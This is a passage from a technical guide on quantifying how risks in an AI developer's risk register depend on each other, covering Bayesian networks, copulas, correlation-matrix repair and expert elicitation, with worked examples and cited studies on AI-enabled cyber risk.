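Funding failure depends on how often those two events coincide. In a year with an incident, they both happen with probability 50% × 60% = 30%. In a year without one, the figure is 5.6% × 15.6%, or about 0.9%. Weighting these by how common such years are gives 3.8%, compared with 2% if the two were independent. Exactly one of them happens in 22.4% of years and neither in 73.8%, so:

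- Funding failure: 3.8% × 50% + 22.4% × 10% + 73.8% × 1.17% = 5%

All four marginal probabilities match the register, and the expected loss is still $3.9 billion.

Very large losses, however, are now much more likely. The judgment, customer loss and funding failure that make up a $35 billion year coincide with probability 3.8% × 50% = 1.9%, or about one year in 53, compared with one in a thousand under independence. All four events happen together with probability 10% × 50% × 60% × 50% = 1.5%, compared with 0.01% under independence. About four in five of the $35 billion years therefore include an incident, which has the smallest expected loss of any risk in the register.

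| Total loss of at least | Chance if independent | Chance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| $4bn | 38.4% | 29.1% |
| $10bn | 24% | 21.5% |
| $20bn | 5% | 5% |
| $30bn | 1% | 3.5% |
| $35bn | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| $39bn | 0.01% | 1.5% |

Small losses become less likely in the network. The same number of bad events falls in fewer years, so the share of years with no loss rises from 61.6% to 70.9%. A company with this register would see more years without a loss than if its risks were independent, and could easily conclude that its risks were lower.

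Dependence between the risks raises the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year's loss lies from the average, by only about a quarter, from $6.2 billion to $7.9 billion. If the risks are independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the four separate variances, which is 38.7 in squared billions of dollars. For each pair of events, dependence adds twice the product of their losses, multiplied by the amount by which their joint probability exceeds its value under independence. Customer loss and funding failure coincide in 3.5% of years instead of 1%, so they add 2 × 10 × 20 × 0.025, or about 10. The six pairs together add 23.1, which brings the variance to 61.8. A finance team that monitored only the standard deviation would miss the nineteenfold rise in the chance of losing $35 billion.

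Filling in the tables can also expose contradictions. Suppose the team had put the chance of funding failure at 20%, not 10%, in years with only one of its two causes. Funding would then fail in 3.8% × 50% + 22.4% × 20% = 6.4% of years, even if it never failed in any other year. That is more than the 5% in the register, so the team would have to revise either the 5% or the new estimates. They would not have noticed the contradiction in a register that listed the risks separately.

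### Updating after an event

When one of the events happens, the team can recalculate the probabilities of the others. In a year with an incident, the company has a 30% chance of suffering both a judgment and a customer loss, a 50% chance of suffering exactly one of them, and a 20% chance of suffering neither. The chance of funding failure rises to 30% × 50% + 50% × 10% + 20% × 1.17% = 20.2%, four times its marginal probability.

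The calculation also works backwards, from effects to causes. An incident and a funding failure occur together in 10% × 20.2% = 2.02% of years, and funding fails in 5%, so the chance that a year with a funding failure also had an incident is 2.02 ÷ 5, or about 40%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call this diagnostic reasoning. Evidence about one possible cause can also change the probability of another. If funding fails in a year without an incident, the chance that the year also had a judgment is 27%. If the team then learns that no major customers left, the chance rises to 33%, because that rules out one of the two possible explanations. If it learns that customers did leave, the chance falls to 23%.

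If the team doesn't know whether an incident has happened, learning that customers have left raises the chance of a judgment from 10% to 18.9%, because both often follow an incident. But the network has no arrow between the two, so once the team knows that an incident has happened, the chance of a judgment is 50% whether or not customers left. That is doubtful, because a severe incident would make both more likely than a moderate one would. In the extreme case where every judgment after an incident came with a customer loss, the chance of a $35 billion year would be 2.9%. To allow for differences in severity, the team could give the incident three states (none, moderate and severe) and add a third row to each table that depends on it.

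### When the tables grow too large

An event with k yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2^k rows, so five causes need 32 rows and ten need 1,024. Drury and colleagues give the general formula, in which the number of rows is the product of the numbers of states of the causes. Nobody can fill in a thousand rows sensibly, and records don't help much when most combinations are rare. Even in the example, a judgment and a customer loss coincide only about once in 26 years.

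The best-known shortcut is the noisy-OR. It needs one number for each cause, the probability that this cause alone would produce the effect. The effect fails to happen only if every cause present fails to produce it:

P(effect given the causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ...

Ten causes then need ten numbers. This assumes that whether one cause produces the effect doesn't depend on whether another does. Two causes together can make the effect more likely than one alone, but only because each has a separate chance of producing it.

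The example register breaks this assumption. The chance of funding failure is 10% after either a judgment or a customer loss alone, but 50% after both. The plain noisy-OR also makes funding failure impossible when neither cause is present, so modellers usually add a background probability. Here it must be 2.9% to keep the chance of funding failure at 10% after each cause alone and 5% overall. The formula then gives a 17% chance of funding failure after both events, and the chance of a $35 billion year falls from 1.9% to 0.6%. The noisy-OR is therefore a poor choice for a developer whose investors would tolerate one of these events but not both, because it understates the risk in the most important row, where both occur.

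Drury and colleagues tested several shortcuts on a table whose true values were known. It came from a medical network based on 205,087 Spanish health records, and gave the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of four causes. They adjusted each shortcut to fit the true table as closely as it could:

- Treating the causes as independent influences, the family to which the noisy-OR belongs, took nine numbers and missed the true probability by an average of 2.3 percentage points.
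- Dropping one cause took twelve numbers and missed by 2.7 points.
- Merging two causes into one with a simple logical rule took eight numbers and missed by 2.1 points.

These are best cases, because a team that doesn't know the true table can't fit a shortcut to it. An error of two percentage points would also be small for a row with a probability of 50% but very large for a row with a probability of 1.17%.

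Merging causes is often the most natural choice for a risk register. If funding failure had six causes, three legal and three commercial, its probability table would need 64 rows. The team could reduce this to four by adding two intermediate events, "legal trouble" and "commercial trouble", each of which happens if any of its three causes does. One lawsuit would then have the same effect on funding as three, so the team should merge only causes that investors would react to in much the same way.

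### Feedback from one year to the next

A Bayesian network can't contain loops because the probabilities it gets by multiplying its tables might then not add up to 100%. Suppose two events each had an arrow to the other, and each was certain to happen if the other did and certain not to happen otherwise. Multiplying their tables would give a 100% probability that both happen and a 100% probability that neither does, for an impossible total of 200%.

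The standard way to spread a loop over time is to make one copy of the network for each period, with arrows that run only forward. The loop through shortened safety testing becomes an arrow from this year's customer loss to next year's incident. Suppose the chance of an incident is 15% in the year after a customer loss and 8.75% after a year without one, which keeps the overall chance at 10%. An incident this year leads to a customer loss with probability 60%, so the chance of another incident next year is 60% × 15% + 40% × 8.75% = 12.5%.

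If the tables stay the same from year to year, this takes only one extra estimate, but they may well change. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that copying the network for each period is technically feasible but adds substantially to the number of estimates and to the uncertainty. They mention a simpler alternative, keeping a network for one period and rebuilding it often. That is probably enough for a developer that reviews its register every quarter.

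### Fault trees, event trees and bands

Engineers had two ways of drawing chains of failures before Bayesian networks existed. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that would produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event and branches forward at each step that could succeed or fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

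A fault tree for the example register would have "loss of $35 billion or more" at the top and an "and" gate beneath it, joining judgment, customer loss and funding failure. An analyst who treated those three as separate basic failures would get 0.1% again. The tree would correctly show that all three have to happen, but to get the probability right the analyst would also have to draw the causes they share. An event tree starting from the incident avoids this error, because each branch can have its own conditional probability. It gives the same answers as the network but doubles in size with every event added. Jackson and colleagues add that the fixed structure of fault trees makes it hard to update the probabilities as evidence arrives, which matters when the AI models change every few months.

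*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's approach to general-purpose AI. Assessors work forward from what a system can do, using event trees, and backward from possible harms, using fault trees. They then rate the harm on a six-level scale and the likelihood in broad bands, because there are no records for calculating exact probabilities. They also examine pairs of system characteristics that could be more dangerous together than apart, and can add Bayesian networks for clusters of related pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues have put the method into a spreadsheet, and an early version was still in its first user tests when they described it.

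They chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". A developer could use the same bands in its own register. If each band covers a factor of ten, a $35 billion year moves up at least one band when its probability rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. The effect of dependence in the example is therefore large enough to show on a coarse scale, and the team can report it without claiming to know that the probability is 1.9% rather than 1.5%.

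### Networks built for frontier AI

The most developed network for frontier AI concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these four estimates gives the expected damage per year.

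The AI's scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, are at the top of each network. Arrows run from these scores to the four quantities and to the separate steps of an attack, so the scores act as a common cause, and a more capable AI changes many of them at once. This is an improvement on most AI risk models, which according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

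Murray and colleagues kept the tables small by assuming that an attack fails if any step fails, so they needed the chance of each step only for the case where the previous step has succeeded. A developer's register can't use the same simplification, because funding can fail without a judgment or a customer loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification also limits their network, which can give the probability that a whole attack succeeds but not the chance of one step given another. The example register's network can give that chance for any two events.

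The baseline without AI used published data on past attacks, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts worked through one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

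They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random outcomes from a model to see how often each result occurs. In each draw, they took all the inputs from the same expert. This preserves the dependence between estimates, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. When quantities are multiplied, dependence can change even the average. If two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3, their product averages 4 when they are independent and 5 when they always move together. The losses in the example register are added instead, so dependence between them doesn't change the average total.

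The results were as follows:

- With the best AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing.
- It fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's view that current AI tools would get in the attackers' way, and partly to its habit of giving narrower ranges than the baseline had.
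- With an AI that could solve every task they used from the two tests, the estimates were considerably higher again.
- None of the four quantities was the main source of the increase across all scenarios.

In the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, the human estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's. Eight of the nine results use only the language model's estimates, so their size deserves little confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer the results as a guide to directions and priorities. They also note that their method estimates average harm and handles extreme events poorly, whereas decision-makers may want to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

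Jackson and colleagues use Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to estimate the probability that a model has crossed a danger threshold. AI developers publish thresholds at which a model would become too dangerous to release without further safeguards, often in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody can measure. Jackson and colleagues propose breaking each threshold into variables and connecting them in a network. Their example, for phishing, links features of the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and features of the defence, such as email filtering, to whether an employee opens a malicious message. The probabilities would come from tests of AI models, threat reports, incident records and expert opinion.

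They offer this network to demonstrate a structure and do not estimate the risk. After building small trial versions, they concluded that enough information exists but that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. They also found no standard method for turning a test score into a probability, a step for which Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgment. However, this network includes defences from the start, while Murray and colleagues left out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI.

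Both networks model harm to society. They include damage to the victims of attacks, whichever company's AI the attackers used, but have no nodes for a developer's lawsuits, customers or investors. A developer could use such a network to inform the first line of its register, since serious misuse of its model would count as an incident. It would have to narrow the estimate from all attackers to those using its own model, and add its own arrows from incident to funding failure. Jackson and colleagues cite engineers' use of Bayesian networks for similar cascades in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can set off a major accident.

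### How far to trust the arrows

The arrows are arguably guesses themselves. The team drew four of twelve possible arrows based on company filings and a few well-known cases, then assigned them invented or estimated numbers. The network may look more scientific than the register it replaced without being based on better information.

Jackson and colleagues reply that a network can at least be inspected, since anyone can see which causes the team included and trace a final probability back to the estimates behind it. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about publishing specific numbers, which lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Assuming that the risks are independent is also a guess, but one that readers can't see.

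Inspection is most useful when the team knows which arrows matter. Removing them in pairs from the example, and adjusting the tables so that every marginal probability stays the same, gives these results:

| Arrows in the diagram | Chance of losing $35bn or more |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Only those from incident | 0.2% |
| Only those into funding failure | 1.0% |
| All four | 1.9% |

The arrows into funding failure have the most influence on the network's results, but they have weaker support from real cases than the link between incidents and lawsuits. A reviewer with only one afternoon should therefore ask investors what would make them withdraw, and examine the lawsuit link later.

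Records of how often two events coincide can't always show which way the arrow between them should point. If the arrow ran from judgment to incident, with a 50% chance of an incident after a judgment and 5.6% otherwise, the two events would have the same joint probabilities. The team therefore has to rely on knowing that people sue after they are harmed. Pointing the arrow the wrong way would not affect the chance of a $35 billion year, but it would mislead anyone deciding which event to prevent.

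Where experts can't agree on the arrows, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests building several models and comparing them. If the models rank the possible responses in the same order, a company can act on the ranking even though the probabilities differ. The versions with arrows in the table give probabilities from 0.2% to 1.9%, which is too wide a range for deciding how much cash to hold. But all of them are above 0.1%, so a team that believes in any of these arrows should stop using the independent figure.

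## Using correlations and copulas when the causes are not modelled

A Bayesian network requires someone to say which event leads to which. This is often too hard in a long register, because twenty risks have 380 possible arrows between them, and for many pairs the risk team may believe only that the two tend to go wrong in the same years. A copula lets the team use that weaker belief. It is a function that joins the risks' separate probability distributions into one joint distribution and describes all the dependence between them, whatever its causes.

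### Separating the dependence from the probabilities

Copulas rest on a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959. Any joint distribution, he showed, splits into the separate distributions of the quantities involved and a copula that links them:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F₁(x₁) is the chance that the first quantity is at most x₁, F is the chance that all the quantities are at or below their stated values at once, and C is the copula. The theorem also works in reverse. Any copula combined with any set of separate distributions gives a proper joint distribution, so a team can add dependence to its register without changing any marginal probability. Hu and O'Hagan (2021), in *Copula Averaging for Tail Dependence in Insurance Claims Data*, explain that this suits insurers, who often already have well-tested models of each kind of loss and want to keep them.

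The events in a risk register either happen or don't, so the usual approach gives each one a hidden variable, which is roughly the pressure towards that event in a given year. The event happens when its hidden variable passes a threshold. For a 10% event, the hidden variable stays below the threshold in 90% of years. C(0.9, 0.9) is then the chance that two such events both stay away, and the chance that both happen is:

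P(both) = 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9) = C(0.9, 0.9) − 0.8

If the events are independent, C(0.9, 0.9) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they coincide in 1% of years. If they always happen together, C(0.9, 0.9) is 0.9, and they coincide in 10% of years. If they never happen together, C(0.9, 0.9) is 0.8.

For a pair of yes-or-no events, then, only one value of the copula matters, and many copulas share that value. Sklar's theorem allows for this because the copula is unique only when the separate distributions are continuous (Ismail, Yu and colleagues, 2014, *A two-component copula with links to insurance*). A team could not identify the right copula even from perfect records of how often incidents and judgments coincide, so it has to choose one by assumption.

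### Simulating a year

The commonest choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated normal (bell-curve) variables. The team applies it by Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw one normal number for each risk, with the chosen correlations between them.
2. Compare each number with its threshold. A standard normal number exceeds 1.28 in 10% of draws, 0.84 in 20% and 1.64 in 5%, so these are the thresholds for the incident and the judgment, the customer loss, and the funding failure.
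3. Add up the losses from the events that happened.
4. Repeat many times, and count the share of simulated years in which the total reached $35 billion.

If every pair has the same hidden correlation ρ (the correlation between the two hidden variables), the first step is easy. Draw one number M that all the risks share and one number E for each risk alone, then combine them:

Z = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E

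Suppose ρ is 0.5 and M is 1.5, a bad year. M contributes 1.06 to each risk's hidden variable. If the separate draws are −0.4 for the incident, 0.5 for the judgment, 0.1 for the customer loss and 0.3 for the funding failure, the hidden variables are, in the same order, 0.78, 1.41, 1.13 and 1.27. Only the judgment and the customer loss pass their thresholds, so this simulated year costs $15 billion.

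Estimating the probability of a rare total takes many simulated years. In 10,000 years, an outcome with a true probability of 0.1% turns up about ten times, give or take three. In a million, it turns up about 1,000 times, give or take 32. A laptop can simulate a million years in seconds, but the extra years only reduce the noise in the simulation and don't correct a badly chosen ρ.

### What a correlation of 0.5 means

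Two 10% events with a hidden correlation of 0.5 coincide in 3.2% of years. The correlation between the events themselves is much lower. To find it, take the amount by which the joint probability exceeds its value under independence, and divide by the most it could exceed it for two events of equal probability:

(0.032 − 0.01) ÷ (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.25

"Correlation 0.5" is therefore ambiguous, and a spreadsheet will not show which meaning was used. The two events coincide in 3.2% of years if 0.5 is the correlation between the hidden variables, and in 5.5% if it is the correlation between the events themselves.

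| Hidden correlation | Two 10% events coincide in | Correlation between the events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% of years | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | 5% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

The hidden correlation has to be about 0.74 to match the network, in which half of all incidents lead to a judgment, although 0.74 sounds far stronger than "half the time".

Correlations between events cause another problem when the events differ in probability. Incidents happen in 10% of years and funding failures in 5%, so even if every funding failure fell in a year with an incident, half the years with incidents would have no funding failure. The correlation between the two events therefore can't exceed 0.69, and an entry of 0.8 would be impossible. Hidden correlations don't have this limit. A team can avoid both problems by asking experts how often one event accompanies the other and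 using software to convert the answer into a hidden correlation.

### A single common factor

The shared number M in the simulation recipe is a common factor. It stands for anything that makes a year bad for every risk at once, such as a market fall or a turn in public opinion against AI. Using the same hidden correlation for all six pairs in the example register gives these results:

| Hidden correlation for every pair | Chance of losing $35bn or more |
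|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% |

Even a weak common factor, at 0.2, makes a year with $35 billion in losses four times as likely as under independence, but doesn't change the expected loss.

Fixing M shows why. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, an ordinary year (M = 0) has a 3.5% chance of a judgment, a 12% chance of customer loss and a 1% chance of funding failure. Once M is known, the risks are independent, so the chance of all three is their product, about 0.004%. M reaches 2 or more in one year in 44. At M = 2, the three chances are 57%, 79% and 37%, and their product is 17%. So nearly all the $35 billion years are among the few in which M is high.

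Each risk can have its own loading, a number from −1 to 1 that sets how strongly it follows M. The hidden correlation between any two risks is then the product of their loadings, so a register of twenty risks would need twenty loadings instead of 190 separate correlations. A negative loading would suit a risk that eases when the others worsen. However, every link between risks has to run through M. If two legal risks depend on the same court ruling and on nothing else in the register, the model needs a second factor to represent that link.

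Common factors also matter within a single item in a developer's accounts. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, treats subscriptions to services such as Claude Code and ChatGPT as insurance, since customers pay a fixed price and some use far more computing than they pay for. In one reported case, a subscriber's usage over two days would have cost about $1,800 at the posted price per token. The provider needs a reserve for months in which heavy use is unusually common. Gomes first assumes that users are independent, so the spread of the total cost, relative to its average, shrinks with the square root of the number of users. A common factor stops the spread from shrinking in this way. With a million users and a correlation of only 0.01 between any two users' costs, the spread is about 100 times what it would be if users were independent. A new feature that leads everyone to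 run longer tasks could easily produce a correlation of that size.

### Tail dependence

Under a Gaussian copula, the chance that one event accompanies another falls towards zero as both become rarer, unless their hidden correlation is exactly 1. The copula therefore has no tail dependence, which is the limiting chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, as the extremes grow rarer.

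The best-known alternative is the t copula. To simulate it, the team draws correlated normal numbers as before and then multiplies all of them by one more random number, the same for every risk. When that number is large, every hidden variable moves far from its average at once. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, build on this construction to produce versions in which some risks are more closely tied than others. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how wild the shared multiplier is. Low values produce many joint extremes, and as ν grows the t copula turns into the Gaussian one. Its tail dependence is:

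λ = 2 × t(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)))

where t is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and a hidden correlation of 0.5, the square root is 1.29 and λ is about 0.25. With a hidden correlation of zero, λ is still about 0.08, so under a t copula even uncorrelated hidden variables are dependent.

The two copulas compare as follows for a pair of equally likely events with a hidden correlation of 0.5.

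| Probability of each event | Chance of one given the other, Gaussian | Same, t with ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian copula, though among the most used in insurance, is unsuited to the one-in-200-year events that matter to insurance regulators. The example register is less exposed to this problem because its events have probabilities of 5% to 20%. Switching from the Gaussian to the t copula raises the share of years in which two 10% events coincide from 3.2% to 3.8%, whereas raising the hidden correlation from 0.5 to 0.74 raises it to 5%. A developer with a similar register should therefore work on the correlation first. The choice of copula matters more if the register includes catastrophes with probabilities of 1% or less, or if losses vary in size and the team wants to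 know whether the largest awards come in the same years as the largest customer losses.

Tail dependence can reverse a model's conclusion as well as change the size of its estimates. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, simulated frost insurance in three regions, with capped payouts based on a weather index rather than the damage. The cap leaves policyholders with most of the cost of the very worst frosts. But when extreme frosts tend to hit all three regions together, the insurer owes the capped payouts in the same year, and the worst of the risk shifts back to the insurer. A portfolio model that measured dependence by correlation alone would miss this reversal.

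Estimating tail dependence from records is hard because it concerns events that have hardly ever happened. Hu and O'Hagan report that direct estimates vary widely and tend to be too high when the true value is small or zero. They prefer to fit several copulas, take the tail dependence of each, and average the results with more weight on the copulas that fit better. They also point out that copulas differ in which extremes they link. The t copula links good extremes as strongly as bad ones, while the Gumbel and Joe copulas link only the large values, which suits a register of losses better.

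### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before 2008, banks pooled US mortgages, or bonds backed by them, and sold slices of the pool to investors. Investors in the riskiest slice bore the losses from the first defaults, and investors in the safest slice lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted. The price of a safe slice therefore depended almost entirely on how likely the borrowers were to default together. Many banks and rating agencies estimated this with a Gaussian copula, often using one hidden correlation for a whole class of loans.

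A simplified example shows how much the safe slice's risk depended on that number. Suppose each mortgage in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and the slice loses money only if more than 20% of the pool defaults. The chance of a loss is 0.4% if the hidden correlation is 0.1, but 4.3% if it is 0.3, which is more than ten times as high. The expected share of defaults is 5% in both cases, so checking the average would not reveal the difference.

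Analysts had estimated their correlations largely from years when US house prices were rising. In those years a borrower in trouble could usually sell or refinance, so defaults came mainly from personal misfortunes such as divorce or illness, which are nearly independent between borrowers. When prices fell nationwide, borrowers in every state lost those options at the same time. Hu and O'Hagan cite the crisis of 2007–2010 as an example of tail dependence.

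How much the copula was to blame is disputable. Lenders had also understated the marginal probabilities, sometimes because they relied on false information about borrowers' incomes, and a t copula using the same figures would still have made the slices look too safe. The mistake more likely to recur elsewhere was estimating dependence from calm years and applying the estimate to a crisis. A frontier AI developer would find this hard to avoid because it has only a few years of records, mostly from years of rapid growth and eager investors.

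### When a correlation matrix is impossible

A team that wants a different hidden correlation for each pair of risks writes them in a correlation matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every risk and 1s on the diagonal. Four risks require six correlations. The correlations constrain each other, so a matrix filled in one pair at a time may contain a combination that no set of variables could have.

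Suppose the head of legal puts the hidden correlation between incident and judgment at 0.9, and the head of sales puts the one between incident and customer loss at 0.9 as well. The risk team then enters 0 for judgment and customer loss, because no arrow joins them in the diagram. Each entry looks reasonable alone. But take the hidden variables for the judgment and the customer loss, add them, and subtract the one for the incident. Each has a variance of 1, so the variance of the result would be:

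1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0 − 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.6

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. This means that two variables with strong enough positive correlations to a third must also be positively correlated with each other. Here, the correlation between the judgment and the customer loss must be at least 0.62. The team mistakenly assumed it was zero because no arrow connected the two, although they share a cause.

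Invalid correlation matrices are common. *Actuarial Risk Matrices* describes how actuaries assemble correlations from different models and then raise some of them to be prudent, and finds that the result is often invalid. Producing a valid matrix quickly becomes harder as the number of risks grows. Hansen (2026), in *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions*, gives a formula for the share of all possible matrices, with entries anywhere from −1 to 1, that are valid. The share is 62% for three risks, 18% for four and about 2 in 100 trillion for ten. Experts don't choose numbers at random, and moderate positive correlations are valid much more often than these figures suggest. Still, a team that judges each of the 190 pairs in a twenty-risk register separately should expect the resulting matrix to be invalid.

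The simplest repair, which *Completing correlation matrices* (2021) mentions, is to multiply every correlation by the same factor below 1 until the matrix becomes valid. In the example, a factor of 0.78 gives 0.70, 0.70 and 0. The standard repair is to find the valid matrix closest to the one the team wrote, measured by the sum of squared changes. Higham (2013), in *the nearest correlation matrix*, recalls that in 2000 no existing method was sure to find it. His own method alternates between removing the impossible variances and resetting the diagonal to 1 until the matrix stops changing. For the example, the nearest valid matrix has correlations of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.11.

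Both repairs barely change the mistaken zero and instead reduce the two 0.9s that experts supplied. At a hidden correlation of 0.9, a judgment accompanies 69% of incidents, and at 0.74 it accompanies 50%, so the software has changed the head of legal's estimate without reporting it. A better repair here is to keep both 0.9s and raise the zero to 0.62 or more. Higham notes that his method can hold chosen entries fixed, and some software lets the user weight each entry, so a team can protect the numbers it has most reason to believe.

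Hansen proves that if a very large matrix contains random errors that are as often too high as too low, repairing it by moving to the nearest valid matrix removes almost all of the total error. This gives little reassurance for a register, because the result applies in the limit of large matrices and concerns the total error, not the error in any single entry. A systematic error, such as an expert's habit of overstating every correlation, can also survive the repair. Hansen recommends methods that can only produce valid matrices. The common factor is one of them, because real variables built from M and E always have a possible set of correlations. Another, developed in *Completing correlation matrices*, is to leave unknown entries blank and let the known ones determine them. In the example, the natural value for the blank entry is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the two hidden variables unrelated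 apart from what they share with the incident's hidden variable.

### Borrowing distributions from other fields

The separate distributions also need evidence, and little is available for AI systems. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process with better records and using it until the AI system has records of its own. An analyst might start with the failure times of older warehouse machinery and add a small chance of an extreme breakdown, or start with the performance of human workers and refit the distribution as results from the AI arrive.

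Perrier demonstrates the idea on an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them, using no data from real AI systems. Manual picking takes 10 units of time on average. Robot picking averages 8 but has a 2% chance of a failure that could last far longer. Perrier modelled the business without AI, with AI in picking only, and with AI in all three steps. The steps were linked using either a Gaussian copula or a Markov chain, in which the business moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

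The table shows the level that the total exceeded in the worst 5% of runs, and the average total in those runs. The two methods use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| | Copula: 5% level | Copula: average beyond it | Markov: 5% level | Markov: average beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| AI in picking | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
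| AI in all steps | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

Using AI in every step lowers the 5% level by 29% in the copula version and raises it by 82% in the Markov version. The only result common to both versions is that the average of the worst runs gets worse. Perrier reads the results as a trade-off in which AI improves typical performance but makes rare failures more severe. In the Markov version, however, the overall average also gets worse.

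The inputs explain much of the disagreement. In the copula version, the total adds the forecasting error, a percentage that can be negative, to the picking and delivery times. The error's standard deviation is by far the largest of the three, at 15 without AI and 10 with it, so the fall in the 5% level mostly reflects the assumption that AI improves forecasting. Perrier also adds rare "extreme" forecasting errors in the AI case, but they average only 3.7, smaller than an ordinary error. Neither version includes a run with independent steps, so the results don't show how much the dependence contributed. The paper is useful as a worked template but gives no evidence about the size of any AI risk.

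Loss data from other industries would suit some lines of a developer's register. Awards against drug or tobacco companies could suggest how large a judgment might be, and Sklar's theorem lets the team insert that distribution without changing the others. But the borrowed data doesn't include the dependence between the developer's risks. For example, records of tobacco awards don't show whether investors in an AI company would withdraw after a similar one.

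### Choosing a method

A common factor can come remarkably close to the network. With a hidden correlation of 0.6 for every pair, it gives almost the same risk curve:

| Total loss of at least | Common factor, hidden correlation 0.6 | Network |
|---|---|---|
| $4bn | 28.0% | 29.1% |
| $10bn | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| $20bn | 5% | 5% |
| $30bn | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| $35bn | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| $39bn | 1.3% | 1.5% |

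The single number 0.6 replaces the network's four estimates, but the only way to get it was to fit it to the network's result. A team that wants to know how much cash to hold can use either model.

The two models differ on almost everything else. After a customer loss, the chance of a judgment in the same year is 30% in the common-factor model and 19% in the network. After both a customer loss and a judgment, the chance of funding failure is 32% in the common-factor model and 50% in the network. The models differ most on the effect of prevention. In the network, preventing every incident would cut the chance of a $35 billion year from 1.9% to 0.4%, because incidents cause most of the judgments and customer losses that contribute to such a year. In the common-factor model, an incident is only a result of a bad year, so preventing it would not change the other three risks.

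A full correlation matrix closes only part of the gap. To match the network's joint probability for each pair among judgment, customer loss and funding failure, the hidden correlations must be 0.31, 0.63 and 0.62. The Gaussian copula then gives a 1.7% chance that all three happen, slightly below the network's 1.9%, because pairwise correlations can't capture that investors would tolerate a judgment or customer loss alone but not both.

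A developer should therefore draw a network for the few large risks whose causes it can describe, particularly if it wants to compare ways of preventing them. A copula with a full correlation matrix makes sense where losses vary in size and the team has enough records to estimate the correlation between each pair of risks, as an insurer does for storm and flood claims. Few developers are in that position. For a long register with little evidence, a single common factor works better, and the team can run it at hidden correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in an afternoon to see whether dependence would change any decision.

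A developer can also combine the methods. It could add an industry-wide shock to the example network as a fifth node, with arrows to customer loss and funding failure. That node would be a common factor for those two risks, and the arrows from the incident would stay in place.

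## Asking experts for probabilities and for dependence

The example network needs nine probabilities, and no developer has had enough incidents or failed funding rounds to calculate them from records. A copula needs fewer numbers, but they are just as hard to find. The risk team therefore has to ask people, and how it asks will affect their answers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. Researchers have developed several good procedures for single probabilities but have done less work on dependence, which a register also needs.

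### Four procedures for a panel

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each expert reads the same briefing and sends in an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the figures and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the median or average of the final estimates. A three-round study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

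The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. They answer alone, meet to discuss their differences, then answer alone again, and the facilitator combines the second set of answers. Nobody has to agree or change their mind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, used this protocol, which splits each question into four parts to reduce overconfidence:

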